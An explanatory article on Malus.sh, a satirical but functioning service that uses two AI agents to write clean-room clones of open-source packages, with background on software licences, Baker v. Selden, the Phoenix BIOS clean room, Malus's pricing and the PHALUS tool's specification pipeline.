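# How Malus.sh uses AI agents to rewrite open-source software without copying its code

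## Background: open-source licences, clean-room design and the makers of Malus

Malus.sh is a website that sells AI-written replacements for open-source software. A customer uploads a list of the open-source packages a program depends on and pays a fee. AI agents then write new packages that should do the same jobs, so that the customer no longer has to follow the original licences. The site is a satire about what AI may do to open source, but 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* reports that a real limited liability company is behind the site and earns revenue from the clones.

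An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. The model receives a task, issues a command to read a file or run a test, for example, gets the result, and continues until the task is finished. Malus uses two kinds of agent. An analyst agent studies the original package and writes a specification of what the package does, without including any of its code. A builder agent receives only the specification and writes the clone from it. Malus calls the barrier between the two a firewall. The arrangement comes from clean-room design, a method computer makers used in the early 1980s to imitate the IBM PC without infringing IBM's copyright.

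### Packages and their licences

Most programs today depend on code written by other people. Programmers publish reusable pieces of code as packages, each with a name and a version number, in public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Some packages are very small. One called left-pad is a few lines of code that add characters to the front of a text until it reaches a given length. When its maintainer deleted it in 2016, software builds failed around the world, often at companies whose engineers had never chosen left-pad but used something else that depended on it.

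A dependency manifest is a file that lists the packages a program needs. JavaScript projects use package.json, Python projects often use requirements.txt, and Rust projects use Cargo.toml. An installer reads the file and downloads the listed packages, then any packages those require, so a short manifest can bring in hundreds of packages. A manifest is also a convenient way to order from Malus, because it already names the packages a company would want to replace.

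Each package normally comes with a licence. Code is copyrighted automatically when someone writes it, and without a licence nobody else has general permission to copy or distribute it. An open-source licence gives that permission on conditions, which vary a good deal.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache let a company put open-source code inside a closed commercial product and sell it, if it meets a few conditions. Under the MIT licence, a company that ships the code must include the author's copyright notice and the text of the licence. The Apache licence has a similar rule, and also requires the company to mark the files it has changed and pass on any notice file that came with the package. It also grants a patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. In practice, companies often put the required attribution on a long page of names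 and notices somewhere in the product's menus.

Copyleft licences impose stricter conditions. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a company that distributes a program derived from GPL code must offer recipients the program's source code under the same licence. This duty applies only when the company distributes the program. A company may modify GPL software and use it internally without publishing anything. It may also run the modified software on its own servers and let customers use it through a browser without publishing the source code, since the customers never receive a copy.

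The AGPL, or Affero GPL, closes that gap. A company that modifies AGPL software and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the modified source. This makes it the most worrying of the common licences for a business that offers only proprietary software through a web page. If the company combines its own code with one AGPL package, even one deep in the dependency tree, it might have to publish that code. How far the obligation reaches depends on what counts as a derived work, which is largely unsettled for software, and many legal departments would rather ban the licence than analyse each case. Mike Nolan, one of the two makers of Malus, told the audience at its launch that many companies now forbid the AGPL even though it has been approved by the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences.

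*Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source into the Public Domain*, an article on the news site Techstrong AI, describes the common corporate fear that a little GPL or AGPL code, included by accident, could force a company to open up an entire application. This fear is somewhat overstated, because a company in breach can instead remove the component and face a claim for the past infringement. Both options are expensive, so companies buy scanning software and employ compliance staff to avoid them. Dylan Ayrey, the other maker, said that some companies pay millions of dollars for the scanners.

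Malus plays on grievances about security as well as licences. At the launch Nolan also listed several security failures, beginning with the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, which let an attacker take over a system by getting it to log a specially written string. Other cases involved maintainers who sabotaged their own packages. The maintainer of node-ipc added code that wiped files on machines with Russian or Belarusian IP addresses, in protest at the invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 the maintainer of colors.js and faker.js sabotaged both packages in protest at large firms that used them without paying. A company that owned its own clone of a package would avoid such updates but would also miss the maintainer's fixes.

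All of these licences depend on copyright. Nolan wrote on the Malus site that "Copyright was the immune system that made open source licenses enforceable." A licence's conditions bind people who need its permission to copy, modify or distribute the protected work. Someone who writes a different program that does the same thing, without taking anything protected from the original, needs no permission and so does not have to provide attribution or source code. Whether a clone is bound by the licence therefore depends on what the copyright in the original program covers.

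### Baker v. Selden: the idea and its expression

The American answer comes from a dispute about bookkeeping. In 1859, Charles Selden published a book that explained a new accounting system and included blank forms for using it. The forms let a bookkeeper see the operations of a day, a week or a month on one page or two facing pages. W. C. M. Baker later sold account books that achieved much the same result with differently arranged columns and different headings. Selden's widow sued for infringement, and the case reached the US Supreme Court in its 1879 term.

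The Court found for Baker. Selden's copyright covered the words in which he explained his system, but not the system itself. An exclusive right to a method has to come from a patent, which the Patent Office grants only after examining whether the method is new. The Court compared Selden to the author of a book about medicines, who can stop others from reprinting the book but gains no exclusive right to make the medicines. It added that where people cannot use a method without using its accompanying forms, the forms are open to the public too.

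Lawyers now call this the distinction between idea and expression, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. In software, a program's behaviour is roughly the idea and its source code is the expression. Ayrey conceded to the FOSDEM audience that the fit is imperfect. Readers of a novel care about its exact words, whereas users of a program hardly ever see the code and want only the behaviour. A clone that replaces every line but keeps the behaviour therefore keeps nearly everything those users valued. The makers state on the site that their process is "perfectly legal" and has been for over a century, a reference to *Baker v. Selden*. That case supports the general principle but concerned ruled paper, and later courts had to decide how to separate idea from expression in a computer program.

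### How Columbia and Phoenix cloned the IBM BIOS

IBM released its Personal Computer in August 1981 and built it mostly from parts that anyone could buy. The processor came from Intel, and the operating system came from Microsoft, which could also license it to other manufacturers. But competitors could not buy the BIOS, about eight kilobytes of built-in software that starts the machine and gives other programs a standard way to reach the keyboard, screen and disks. Programs used the BIOS by calling routines at fixed entry points, so a rival computer could run IBM PC software reliably only if its own BIOS handled the same calls in the same way.

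IBM had printed the full BIOS listing in its Technical Reference Manual. Any engineer could read it, much as any programmer can read open-source code, and some clone makers copied it.

Columbia Data Products, a small manufacturer in Maryland, took the slower route. Slashdot's *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, a post that quotes the 404 Media article at length, describes how one team examined IBM's BIOS and wrote specifications for a compatible one. A second team, which had never been exposed to IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS to meet them. Much of the work was in matching the way IBM's BIOS laid out memory and set up its table of interrupts (the numbered signals through which programs call it). Columbia's engineers tested the result by trial and error against many expansion cards and programs from other companies.

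Columbia showed the finished computer, the MPC 1600, in June 1982, ten months after IBM launched its PC. In that time Columbia had developed the whole machine as well as its BIOS. The Computer History Museum's *Columbia personal computer* lists the MPC 1600 as the first IBM PC clone and credits the clean room with keeping the company out of a copyright lawsuit.

Franklin Computer had copied the built-in software of the Apple II and argued that copyright did not protect code in machine-readable form. In August 1983 a federal appeals court rejected the argument, becoming the first American appeals court to hold that copyright could protect a BIOS. IBM meanwhile pursued Corona Data Systems, Eagle Computer and Handwell over their BIOS code, and all three settled and had to rewrite it. After these disputes, clone makers wanted a BIOS they could license without risking a lawsuit.

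Phoenix Technologies, a Boston software company, set out to sell them one. It did the work during 1983 and the first part of 1984, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Engineers on the first side read the BIOS listing in IBM's manual.
2. They wrote a specification of the interface, which set out such things as the call points, the character tables and the interrupt vectors. They put none of IBM's code in it. In clean-room work a lawyer usually reads the specification at this stage, to make sure that no protected material has slipped through.
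3. Phoenix gave the specification to someone who had never seen IBM's code or its manual. Some accounts describe a single programmer here and others a small team. They agree that the background was in the Texas Instruments TMS9900, a different chip from the Intel processor in the PC.
4. The second side wrote the new BIOS from the specification, and Phoenix kept a record of what the two sides said to each other.

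The choice of a TMS9900 programmer guarded against unintentional copying, since someone who had worked on Intel machines might have seen IBM's routines and reproduced them from memory. Malus raises the same concern, because the original package may have been in the training data of the builder agent's model.

*Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source into the Public Domain* reports that the Malus site puts the Phoenix effort at about four months of engineering time. The longer span of 1983 to 1984 probably includes testing and preparation for sale. Phoenix introduced the product in May 1984, charged clone makers $290,000 for a licence, and took out a $2 million insurance policy against copyright suits to reassure them.

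Copyright forbids copying code, but not independently writing similar code. A clean room helps a defendant show that it wrote its code independently. If Phoenix's programmer had no access to IBM's code, then any resemblance had to come from the specification, ordinary programming habits or the demands of compatibility. An American court first accepted such evidence at the end of the 1980s, in a dispute between the chip makers NEC and Intel. NEC had not used a strict clean room for its product, but for the trial it hired an outside contractor who saw only specifications. Parts of the contractor's code still resembled Intel's, and the judge inferred that compatibility left little choice about how to write those parts. Free-software developers have also relied on clean rooms, for instance in ReactOS, an open-source operating system that aims to run Windows programs.

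The separation at Phoenix may have been less tidy than the usual story suggests. Ayrey and Nolan interviewed one of the company's engineers, identified only as Dave, who had worked on the side that studied IBM's BIOS. They reported that the job took months of back and forth, and that the line between what the two sides could and could not share blurred at times. They gave no example, and this is a second-hand account of events some forty years old, so it does not show that any of IBM's code reached the other side. But it does point to a weakness in the method. A specification is never complete at the first attempt, so the second side has questions that someone who has read the original must answer. Each answer could reveal how IBM wrote a routine as well as what the routine does, which is a good reason to keep a record of the exchange.

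The two makers also asked Dave whether it was fair to copy a product that others had paid to develop. He thought copying could make the original investment worthless, but said of his own job that Phoenix had put in work too, though not the work IBM had done. Ayrey and Nolan rest much of their argument on this answer. They argue that few companies bothered with clean rooms when one took months of skilled labour, and that a machine that does the job in minutes removes this restraint. This is persuasive as an account of the economics. However, they also told the audience that Baker had won because of the effort he put in, but the Supreme Court ruled for him because Selden's copyright did not cover the accounting system. That reasoning applies equally to fast and slow imitators, so anyone who thinks speed should matter has to argue for changing the law.

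### Ayrey, Nolan and the launch of Malus

Dylan Ayrey founded the computer security company Truffle Security, which is built around TruffleHog, his open-source tool for finding passwords and keys that programmers have left in code by mistake. Mike Nolan is a software architect at the United Nations Development Programme, where he works with developing countries on software for nature and climate programmes. He has worked in open source for more than a decade and also researches its political economy (who does the work and who profits from it).

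Their idea came from an incident in 2025. In *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, Ayrey and Nolan say that the database company MongoDB used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to recreate thousands of lines from a copyleft project and released the result under the Apache licence. The prompts were still in the repository for anyone to read. On stage they identified the project as TruffleHog, which carries the AGPL, and the material as about 700 of its rules. Ayrey added that MongoDB had carelessly left some of the original code in place. This is the aggrieved party's account, but if it is right, MongoDB's version was not a clean-room rewrite. Malus is partly a demonstration of how someone might do the same thing with more care.

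They presented it on 31 January 2026 in Brussels at FOSDEM, a large annual conference of open-source developers, in the track on law and policy. The talk was half lecture and half theatre. The two used sound effects and props as they travelled through the history of copyright. Nolan gradually turned into the villain, while Ayrey played his horrified partner. Near the end, Nolan announced that the website was live and connected to Stripe, a payment processor. His character said that open source had lost and that he was tired of being on the losing side. Much of the text on the Malus site is in the same voice, so its boasts are not necessarily technical claims.

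In a 404 Media interview passage that Slashdot reprinted, Nolan said he built a working service because he expected pure satire to be dismissed, as his earlier research on open source had been. He said that research was "largely dismissed by open source tech workers", who believed they were too special and too intelligent to end up on the wrong side of layoffs or the economics. A service that charges a card and delivers code is harder to dismiss. The makers are also selling the thing they warn against, which they openly acknowledge. On the site, they respond to the complaint that they exploit open-source contributors by calling it "a reasonably accurate description of our business model", and of every company that uses open source and gives nothing back.

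The talk reached a fairly specialised audience. The wider argument began on 12 March, when the site appeared on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. On the same day Willison (2026), in *MALUS*, a short post on his programming blog, called it "brutal satire" and admitted that he had needed a moment to confirm it was a joke. One participant in the FOSDEM chat reported that almost everyone he had shown the site to took it for a real business. The Techstrong AI article instead treated Malus as a mock site for a fake service. The 404 Media article of 21 April brought the story to the general technology press and included Nolan's assurance that the service works and that paying customers will receive the code.

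## Ordering a clone: upload, limits, price and delivery

A customer uploads a dependency manifest to Malus.sh. The site reads the package names in the file, looks each one up in a public registry and calculates a price from the package sizes listed there. If the customer accepts the quote, they pay by card through Stripe. The agents then create the clones, which the customer receives with a pack of ten specification documents and a licence called MalusCorp-0.

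The customer never has to show Malus its own code, but Malus learns from the manifest which packages the company uses and would like to replace.

### Upload and lookup

The lookup checks that each package exists. In March 2026 a Hacker News user reported that any package.json file led to a payment page if its entries matched real npm packages. The lookup also has to find each package's unpacked size, the space its files take up once decompressed, because the price and one of the limits depend on it.

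Malus accepts up to 50 packages per order, each no larger than 10 MB unpacked. Most JavaScript packages are far smaller, but the size limit rules out some very popular ones, such as version 5 of the TypeScript compiler, which takes up more than 20 MB.

The limit of 50 is harder to interpret. A package.json file normally names only the packages that a project uses directly. If Malus also counted the packages those require, many ordinary web projects would exceed the limit. If it counts only the named packages, the packages beneath them would be removed only if the builder agent writes self-contained clones, and the makers do promise code with no dependencies on strangers. Any original dependency that a clone still calls would keep its licence. This matters most to a company worried about an AGPL package several levels down, which its package.json might not name.

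The site lists eight package ecosystems, each consisting of a programming language's registry and the tools that install from it, but the pricing text refers only to npm. One Hacker News user tested the wider claim by uploading a requirements.txt file listing chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. The site rejected the file and accepted only package.json. Ayrey and Nolan may have added the other ecosystems since then, but the outside reports of successful quotes all concern npm.

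### The price

Another user in the same Hacker News discussion pasted the site's pricing rules. Each package costs one cent per kilobyte, with a minimum of one cent. The whole order costs at least 50 cents, which the rules describe as Stripe's processing floor, and there is no base fee. As a formula:

order price = max($0.50, sum over all packages of max($0.01, $0.01 × size in KB))

The following examples apply it to orders of different sizes.

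| Order | Total unpacked size | Price |
|---|---:|---:|
| One 20 KB package | 20 KB | $0.50 (raised from $0.20) |
| Lodash | about 1,378 KB | $13.78 |
| One package at the size limit | 10,240 KB | $102.40 |
| Fifty packages at the size limit | 512,000 KB | $5,120.00 |

The site quoted $13.78 for Lodash, a widely used JavaScript library of functions for handling lists, objects and text. Readers can check the formula against this quote because npm separately publishes the package's size, about 1.41 million bytes. At one cent per kilobyte of 1,024 bytes, the price comes to within a few cents of the quote.

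Early visitors disagreed about how Malus calculated its prices. The user who had tried to order chardet then uploaded a package.json from a GitHub project called require-gpl, received a price, and guessed that Malus charged a flat dollar per megabyte. The published formula gives about ten times as much. Lodash would have cost roughly $1.35 at a dollar per megabyte, so the guess was probably wrong.

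Size is a crude measure of the work needed to clone a package. The Lodash package contains the whole library in one file, compressed copies of that file, and many of the same functions as separate small files. The customer pays for all of these, although a clone would need to implement each function only once. A package can also be cheap but hard to replace if it consists of a few lines that rely on a much larger package for its main functions.

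Malus can hardly make money on its smallest orders. Stripe's standard American fee for an online card payment is 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, which leaves Malus about 19 cents from a minimum order to pay for one agent to study the package and another to rewrite it. Larger orders leave much more money for this work, and language models have been getting cheaper quickly, but Malus charges by the kilobyte no matter how many attempts the agents need.

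Some customers would gain little from a clone. Lodash, for example, already has the permissive MIT licence, so a company that paid $13.78 to clone it would only avoid having to include a copyright notice and the licence text. Buying a clone makes more commercial sense for a copyleft package, but Malus charges the same rate for both kinds.

### The licence and the guarantee

The makers say the MalusCorp-0 licence has no attribution requirement, copyleft or other obligations. A customer could therefore change the clone, put it in a proprietary product and sell it without publishing anything or crediting anyone. The customer could also give the clone away, since a licence with no obligations cannot require secrecy.

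Such terms are unusual but not new. MIT-0 is the MIT licence without the attribution requirement, and zero-clause BSD makes much the same change to another common permissive licence. Tangermann, in *Devious New AI Tool "Clones" Software*, an April 2026 article on the technology site Futurism, reports that the programmer Dan Blanchard eventually put zero-clause BSD on a version of chardet he had rewritten with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. MalusCorp-0 differs because Malus applies it to replacements for other people's packages. Its value to a customer depends on whether the clone is free of the original copyright, since Malus cannot waive rights that belong to the developers of the original package, such as Lodash.

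Malus also promises that if a clone turns out to infringe the original licence, it will give a full refund and "relocate our corporate headquarters to international waters". The relocation is plainly a joke. The refund might be a real promise, but a company that lost a case over its Lodash clone would get back only $13.78. American courts can normally award at least $750 in statutory damages for infringement of a registered work, and the legal fees would usually be far higher.

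Commercial software suppliers often offer an indemnity, under which they pay some or all of the customer's costs if a third party sues. In its footer, Malus instead offers the service "as is", without warranty, and disclaims responsibility for legal consequences, moral implications and "late-night guilt spirals". Apart from the last two items, this is an ordinary disclaimer, common in software and included with most open-source packages. Customers should probably assume that they bear the legal risk.

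Other parts of the page are jokes. The testimonials are invented, including one from "Chad Stockholder", engineering director of Profit First LLC, who says that "guilt doesn't show up on quarterly reports". A footer link advertises "Emergency AGPL Removal". A package called "Total Liberation" is listed at $50,000, a price unrelated to the pricing formula. At a cent per kilobyte, that sum would buy nearly ten orders of the maximum size. The jokes appear alongside an upload form, a registry lookup and a price calculation that outsiders have used, so they do not settle whether the service is real.

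### Does a paying customer receive the code?

"It works," Nolan told 404 Media in an interview that Slashdot excerpted. "The Stripe charge will provide you the thing." He is in a position to know, but he is also the seller, and his satire has less force if the claim is false. 404 Media also reported in its own words that Malus does exactly what it advertises and that the company behind it is making money.

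Tangermann writes of "real paying customers", but the article's account of Malus comes from 404 Media, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

The Hacker News users provide evidence that does not come from the makers. Two of them uploaded manifests and reached what appeared to be a genuine Stripe page, but neither reported paying. One wondered whether Malus would refund everybody or "file the serial numbers off" the code. A working payment page shows that the makers built more than a parody, but they could still have delivered nothing and refunded the money.

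The trade-press article, by contrast, called Malus a mock site for a fake service and its technical explanation a fabrication. The article follows the site's text and mentions no attempt to place an order. Much of that text is absurd, so the conclusion was reasonable based on reading it. Willison and most of the Hacker News commenters also took the site for a joke. But a joke site can have a working checkout, and Nolan's statement and 404 Media's report are stronger evidence on whether paying customers receive code.

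Malus therefore probably delivers something to people who pay. The best evidence of the code's quality would be a purchased clone that anyone could inspect, but no buyer appears to have published or even described one. This is a little surprising, since a test costs as little as 50 cents and the licence would allow publication. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that companies have a reason to keep quiet, because a plaintiff could use the order itself in court as evidence of a malicious copy. That would not deter a curious programmer who bought a clone of some tiny package for fun.

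The size of the business is also unclear, since no revenue figure has been made public. "Making money" could describe a company with corporate clients or one that has sold a few dozen small orders to people who enjoyed the joke. Some early readers doubted there was much of a market, and one asked who would pay for a copy when companies were not paying for the original. That objection is fair for the many packages under permissive licences, but it overlooks the companies that already spend heavily to avoid copyleft code.

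### The service in late 2026

There is no public confirmation that Malus was still filling orders in late 2026, and no report that it had closed. The latest record of Nolan is from 20 October, when Koebler interviewed him for *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* (2026) about a wave of AI-made clones of commercial software. By then people were using AI to copy features from Adobe and Microsoft products and to replace the software on their televisions.

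Nolan said engineers kept telling him that the subscription software business was dying because AI had made it so easy to recreate the functions a customer wanted. But he told Koebler that he was unsure how many businesses would adopt the clones, since many people were making them for fun, maintaining software takes a lot of work, and some clones might prove too unreliable for real use. His statement in April that Malus works is consistent with this doubt, because a customer can receive the promised code and then decide not to rely on it.

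Customers also have alternatives that charge no fee. PHALUS takes a dependency manifest and runs a similar procedure with two agents. According to its documentation, *phalus 0.5.0*, it has no user accounts and takes no payments. Users run it on their own machines with their own API keys (credentials that let a program call a commercial AI model) and pay the model's provider for what they use. Reverse Engineer Anything helps an AI agent investigate how an application works without its source code and build a version of a feature for the user. Koebler found that it had more than 342,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on the code-hosting site GitHub. In March, someone on Hacker News said that a $200-a-month subscription to a general coding agent already provided the service Malus offered.

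With any of these, a company would still lack a maintainer. Another Hacker News commenter observed that companies often use an open-source package as much for the upkeep as for the code, and a company that replaces the package takes on that work. A reader on Slashdot asked where to buy support when a Malus clone fails, and others joked that support would mean running the process again on the latest version of the original. The pricing rules quoted in March contain no charge or allowance for updates, so a customer who wanted the fixes in a new release of Lodash would have to add them to the clone or pay about $13.78 for another one, while users of the original could install the update for free.

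## Writing the specification: what the first agent reads

Ayrey and Nolan have given two different accounts of what the analyst agent reads before writing a specification. In their FOSDEM demonstration, they gave a chatbot the full source code of left-pad. According to the Malus website, its analyst agents read only README files, API documentation and type definitions. A README introduces a package and usually shows a few examples. API documentation describes the functions that other programs can call, and type definitions list the kinds of value each function accepts and returns.

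Malus has not published its agents' instructions or the software that runs them, so outsiders cannot check which design the paid service uses. The demonstration is weak evidence of that design because it used only two ordinary ChatGPT conversations and none of Malus's software. The website's account is about the paid service, but it appears on a page full of jokes and sales claims.

### Source code or documentation

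Ayrey began the demonstration with the simplest method, asking an AI to remake left-pad. He pointed out that the AI has seen the original code, so it might copy a line or two, and nobody could easily tell. His solution was to use two AIs. He pasted left-pad's code into ChatGPT and asked for a detailed specification that covered every aspect of how the package works but included none of its code. He then pasted the specification, which was longer than the package, into a new conversation and asked for an implementation.

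Having the first agent read the source code follows the Phoenix precedent fairly closely, since Phoenix's engineers also read IBM's BIOS listing before writing their specification. The main argument for it is completeness, because the code determines what the program does with every input, while maintainers write documentation for typical users and leave out a good deal.

Left-pad is small enough to show this in full. Programming Praxis (2016), a blog of programming exercises, printed its code three days after the maintainer deleted the package. The function has ten lines, not counting blank ones, and takes three arguments: the text, the length the caller wants, and an optional padding character. It works as follows:

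1. It converts the text argument to a string, so that numbers work too.
2. It uses a space as the padding if the caller gave none. The test for this is `!ch && ch !== 0`. JavaScript treats several values as false, including the empty string, null and the number 0, and the second half of the test makes an exception for 0.
3. It subtracts the length of the text from the length the caller wants.
4. It runs a loop that puts the padding in front of the text once for each missing character.

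An analyst that has read this code could describe the loop in two ways. It could write that the function starts a counter at minus one, raises it before each comparison and adds the padding to the front of the text on every pass. That sentence contains no code, but a builder that followed it would write almost the same loop as the original. The analyst could instead describe only the result. If s is the text, L the length the caller wants and c the padding, the function returns

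c repeated n times, followed by s, where n = max(0, ⌈L − length of s⌉)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The formula leaves the builder free to use a loop, a built-in function or anything else. A model that has just read the source could easily write the loop description instead, especially when asked to describe every aspect of how the package works. In a larger program, it could pass on much more of the original author's work, such as the division into internal functions, the order of the steps and the layout of the data. A court might treat some of that as protected expression.

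The documentation-only design is attractive because an analyst that never receives the source cannot pass on such details from it, although its model may have memorized them in training. However, a README is also copyrighted, and the analyst could copy its sentences. Type definitions can also contain text from the source. When a package is written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, the compiler can generate the definition files from the package's code and keep the names and comments in it. But these files mostly describe the public interface, and a clone has to reproduce that interface's function names to work as a replacement.

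Because the first agent doesn't read the source code, the clone can only be as good as the documentation. Some packages have thorough manuals, but many of the small ones that fill most dependency trees have only a README with a few examples.

### How PHALUS collects and trims documentation

PHALUS shows how a documentation-only analyst might work, though it is a separate project and its code is no proof of what Malus does. Its analyst never receives source code, which matches the process described on the Malus website. Its developers present PHALUS as a replication of the core procedure that Malus demonstrated at FOSDEM, but the chatbot in that demonstration did receive source code. PHALUS also has the same default limits as Malus on the number and size of packages, but its developers could have taken those from the public site.

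PHALUS begins by looking up the package in its registry, which supplies a description, the licence, the address of the code repository and often a homepage. The code of *phalus 0.5.0* then looks for documents in three places:

- the README in the package's GitHub repository
- the page at the homepage address, which PHALUS reduces to plain text
- for npm packages, type definitions from DefinitelyTyped, a large collection that volunteers maintain

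A PHALUS design draft dated 24 March 2026 lists more sources, including release notes, command-line help text and a project's wiki. Version 0.5.0 does not look for these separately. It downloads only the page at the homepage address and does not follow links. Lodash, for example, keeps its function-by-function manual on a separate page from its homepage, so PHALUS would have to rely on the README and the type definitions.

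Users cannot switch off the rule against source code. The *Pipeline* chapter of PHALUS's manual describes a filter that rejects any file with a source-code extension such as .js or .py, except type definitions (.d.ts), and logs the rejection. The draft also bars test files, on the grounds that they reveal implementation details. This excludes useful information, because programmers often write tests for the odd cases that a README omits.

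Documentation can contain code, so PHALUS removes long examples. It counts the lines in each fenced block, a section of a README that the author has marked as code. By default, it keeps blocks of up to ten lines and deletes longer ones completely. The developers reason that a short example shows how to call a function, while a long one may show how to build it. Line count is a crude test, because a ten-line block could hold nearly all of left-pad, and a much longer one could contain only harmless calls and their results.

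In version 0.5.0, PHALUS also applies the limit to only one of the three sources, the README, and not to the homepage text or the type definitions. An example that it deletes from the README can therefore still reach the analyst from the homepage.

Another problem is that when someone orders an older release, the specification can carry the old version number but describe the new behaviour. PHALUS requests the README from GitHub without specifying a version, so it gets the one on the repository's default branch, which is normally the newest. It also takes the latest type definitions from DefinitelyTyped. For example, version 5 of Chalk, a JavaScript package that colours text in a terminal, dropped support for `require`, the older way of loading a package, and many projects stayed on version 4 for that reason. A clone of version 4 written from the current README might not load in those projects.

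If PHALUS cannot get a README, it logs a warning and continues with whatever else it has found. In version 0.5.0, the step that collects documents succeeds even if it finds none. The analyst would then have little more than the registry's description of the package, and would have to invent the rest or recall it from training.

### The ten-document specification pack

PHALUS's analyst turns this material into ten files, the same number that Malus promises its customers. The manual's *Pipeline* chapter lists their names and contents. The last column of the table shows what a specification of left-pad could contain.

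| Document | Contents | Example for left-pad |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | Purpose, scope and intended uses | Pads text on the left |
| 2. API surface | All public functions, with their inputs and outputs | One function with three arguments |
| 3. Behaviour | A detailed account of what each function does | Adds padding until the text reaches the requested length |
| 4. Edge cases | Boundary cases and error conditions in the documentation | Text that already has the requested length stays the same |
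| 5. Configuration | Options, defaults and environment variables | The default padding is a space |
| 6. Type definitions | The public interface in TypeScript notation | The length is a number |
| 7. Error catalogue | Error types, messages and codes | None in the documentation |
| 8. Compatibility | Platforms, runtimes and version notes | Runs in Node.js |
| 9. Test scenarios | Tests of outputs, based on the documentation | `leftpad('foobar', 6)` returns `'foobar'` |
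| 10. Metadata | Original name, version and licence, and the time of analysis | left-pad, 1.1.3, WTFPL |

The npm registry's record of azer's *left-pad* (2014) lists a BSD licence for the 2014 and 2015 releases. For the 2016 releases it lists the WTFPL, which lets people do whatever they like with the code. Ayrey told the FOSDEM audience that left-pad had no licence in 2016, but may have meant that the package came without a licence file.

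The files overlap a good deal. A function's arguments belong in both the API surface and the type definitions, and an edge case may appear in the behaviour document, the edge-case list and the tests. The repetition gives the builder several chances to pick up a requirement, but the files can also contradict one another.

In the analyst's standing instructions, the developers tell it, "You have NEVER seen the source code of this package." They ask it to record inputs, outputs, options, errors and any documented edge cases. It must not guess at the internal workings, include algorithms that the documentation does not mention, or copy code from the examples. These are sensible rules for keeping expression out of the specification. But the claim that the analyst has never seen the code may be false, because popular packages appear all over the web and may well be in the model's training data.

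The rule against copying is harder to apply to the error catalogue. Programs sometimes check the exact wording of an error message to decide what to do next, so a fully compatible clone would have to repeat the original author's words. A short message such as "invalid length" probably raises no copyright issue, but a large package can have hundreds of longer ones.

In version 0.5.0 the analyst is hardly an agent in the usual sense. PHALUS sends the documents to a language model in a single request, with no loop in which the model could look up something it missed. The model's reply is limited to 8,192 tokens, units of text that each average about three quarters of an English word. By version 0.7.0 the default limit had doubled to 16,384. That is plenty for left-pad, but Lodash has around 300 functions, so even the larger limit allows only about 55 tokens, or some 40 words, per function across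 all ten documents. A type signature and one example could use that up. The specification of a large package therefore has to leave out much of the documentation, even if the analyst understands all of it.

PHALUS stores each finished specification and reuses it if the package version and the documents have not changed. Version 0.5.0 does not check which model wrote it, so a user who switches to a better model would still get the old specification unless they clear the stored copy.

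A person can also review the pack before the builder starts. PHALUS's *Cookbook* explains how to stop after the analysis, edit the files and build from the edited files. This review could serve the same purpose as the lawyer's reading in a traditional clean room. The *Cookbook* mostly describes editing the files to add requirements, such as that a function must reject very long inputs. Editing could also let source code back into the specification, because someone who has read the original could make corrections from memory or with the code open. PHALUS would have no way to detect this.

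### Specifying left-pad from its README

The README of azer's *left-pad*, as it stood on GitHub after the 2016 deletion, has three examples. Padding "foo" to length 5 puts two spaces in front of it. Padding "foobar" to length 6 changes nothing. The third, `leftpad(1, 2, 0)`, returns "01".

A careful analyst could learn from these examples that the function accepts numbers as well as text, pads with spaces by default and never shortens its input. The third example covers the code's special case for 0. Without that exception, JavaScript would treat the number 0 as missing, and the function would return a space followed by 1. The README shows this case but does not explain it. If the analyst wrote only that callers can pad with zeros, the builder might test the text character "0", which works without the exception, and miss the number 0.

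The README doesn't describe padding with more than one character. In the call `leftpad('a', 3, 'xy')`, the text is two characters short of the requested three, so the loop runs twice. It adds all of "xy" each time, and the result is "xyxya", which is five characters long.

A modern builder would probably use `padStart`, a function built into JavaScript since 2017, instead of writing a loop. It is now the recommended replacement in left-pad's registry entry. Given the same arguments, `padStart` cuts the padding to fit and returns "xya". The table compares the 2016 code with a clone that converts its input to a string and then calls `padStart`.

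| Call | 2016 left-pad | Clone that uses `padStart` | In the 2016 README? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `leftpad(1, 2, 0)` | "01" | "01" | Yes |
| `leftpad('a', 3, 'xy')` | "xyxya" | "xya" | No |
| `leftpad('a', 3, '')` | two spaces, then "a" | "a" | No |
| `leftpad('a', 3, null)` | two spaces, then "a" | "nua" | No |
| `leftpad('a', 2.5)` | two spaces, then "a" | one space, then "a" | No |

This clone passes all three examples in the README but differs from the original in four of the five calls above. Few callers would want "xyxya", and some would call it a bug. The empty string is a more realistic problem. If a program reads its padding character from a settings file and the user has left that setting blank, the original falls back to spaces and keeps a report's columns aligned, but the clone adds no padding and the columns shift.

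Later maintainers of left-pad improved the README. The version in the npm registry includes a note that the padding should be a single character, but that the function raises no error if it is longer. An analyst could put that in the edge-case document, but the note doesn't specify whether the builder's function should return "xyxya" or "xya".

The improved README also exceeds PHALUS's limit on code examples. Its four examples are in a single block of 13 lines, counting blank lines. If PHALUS fetched this text as a README, it would delete the whole block, including both examples of padding with zeros. With one fewer example, the block would have been exactly ten lines long, and PHALUS would have kept it.

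For left-pad, the examples would probably get through via the package's homepage. PHALUS's quick-start guide uses version 1.1.3, from October 2016, as its sample package, and the registry lists that version's repository under an address that begins with "git+ssh". The GitHub part of PHALUS removes any leading "git+" and then recognises only addresses that begin with "https", so it will skip the README unless the registry step rewrites the address. PHALUS will then try the homepage, which is the GitHub page where the README appears, and the ten-line limit does not apply there. But PHALUS reduces each run of spaces to a single space when it turns a web page into text, so the first example would show "foo" with one space in front instead of the two needed to make five characters. A good model would probably notice the mistake, but it affects the number of spaces, and adding the right number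 is left-pad's only job.

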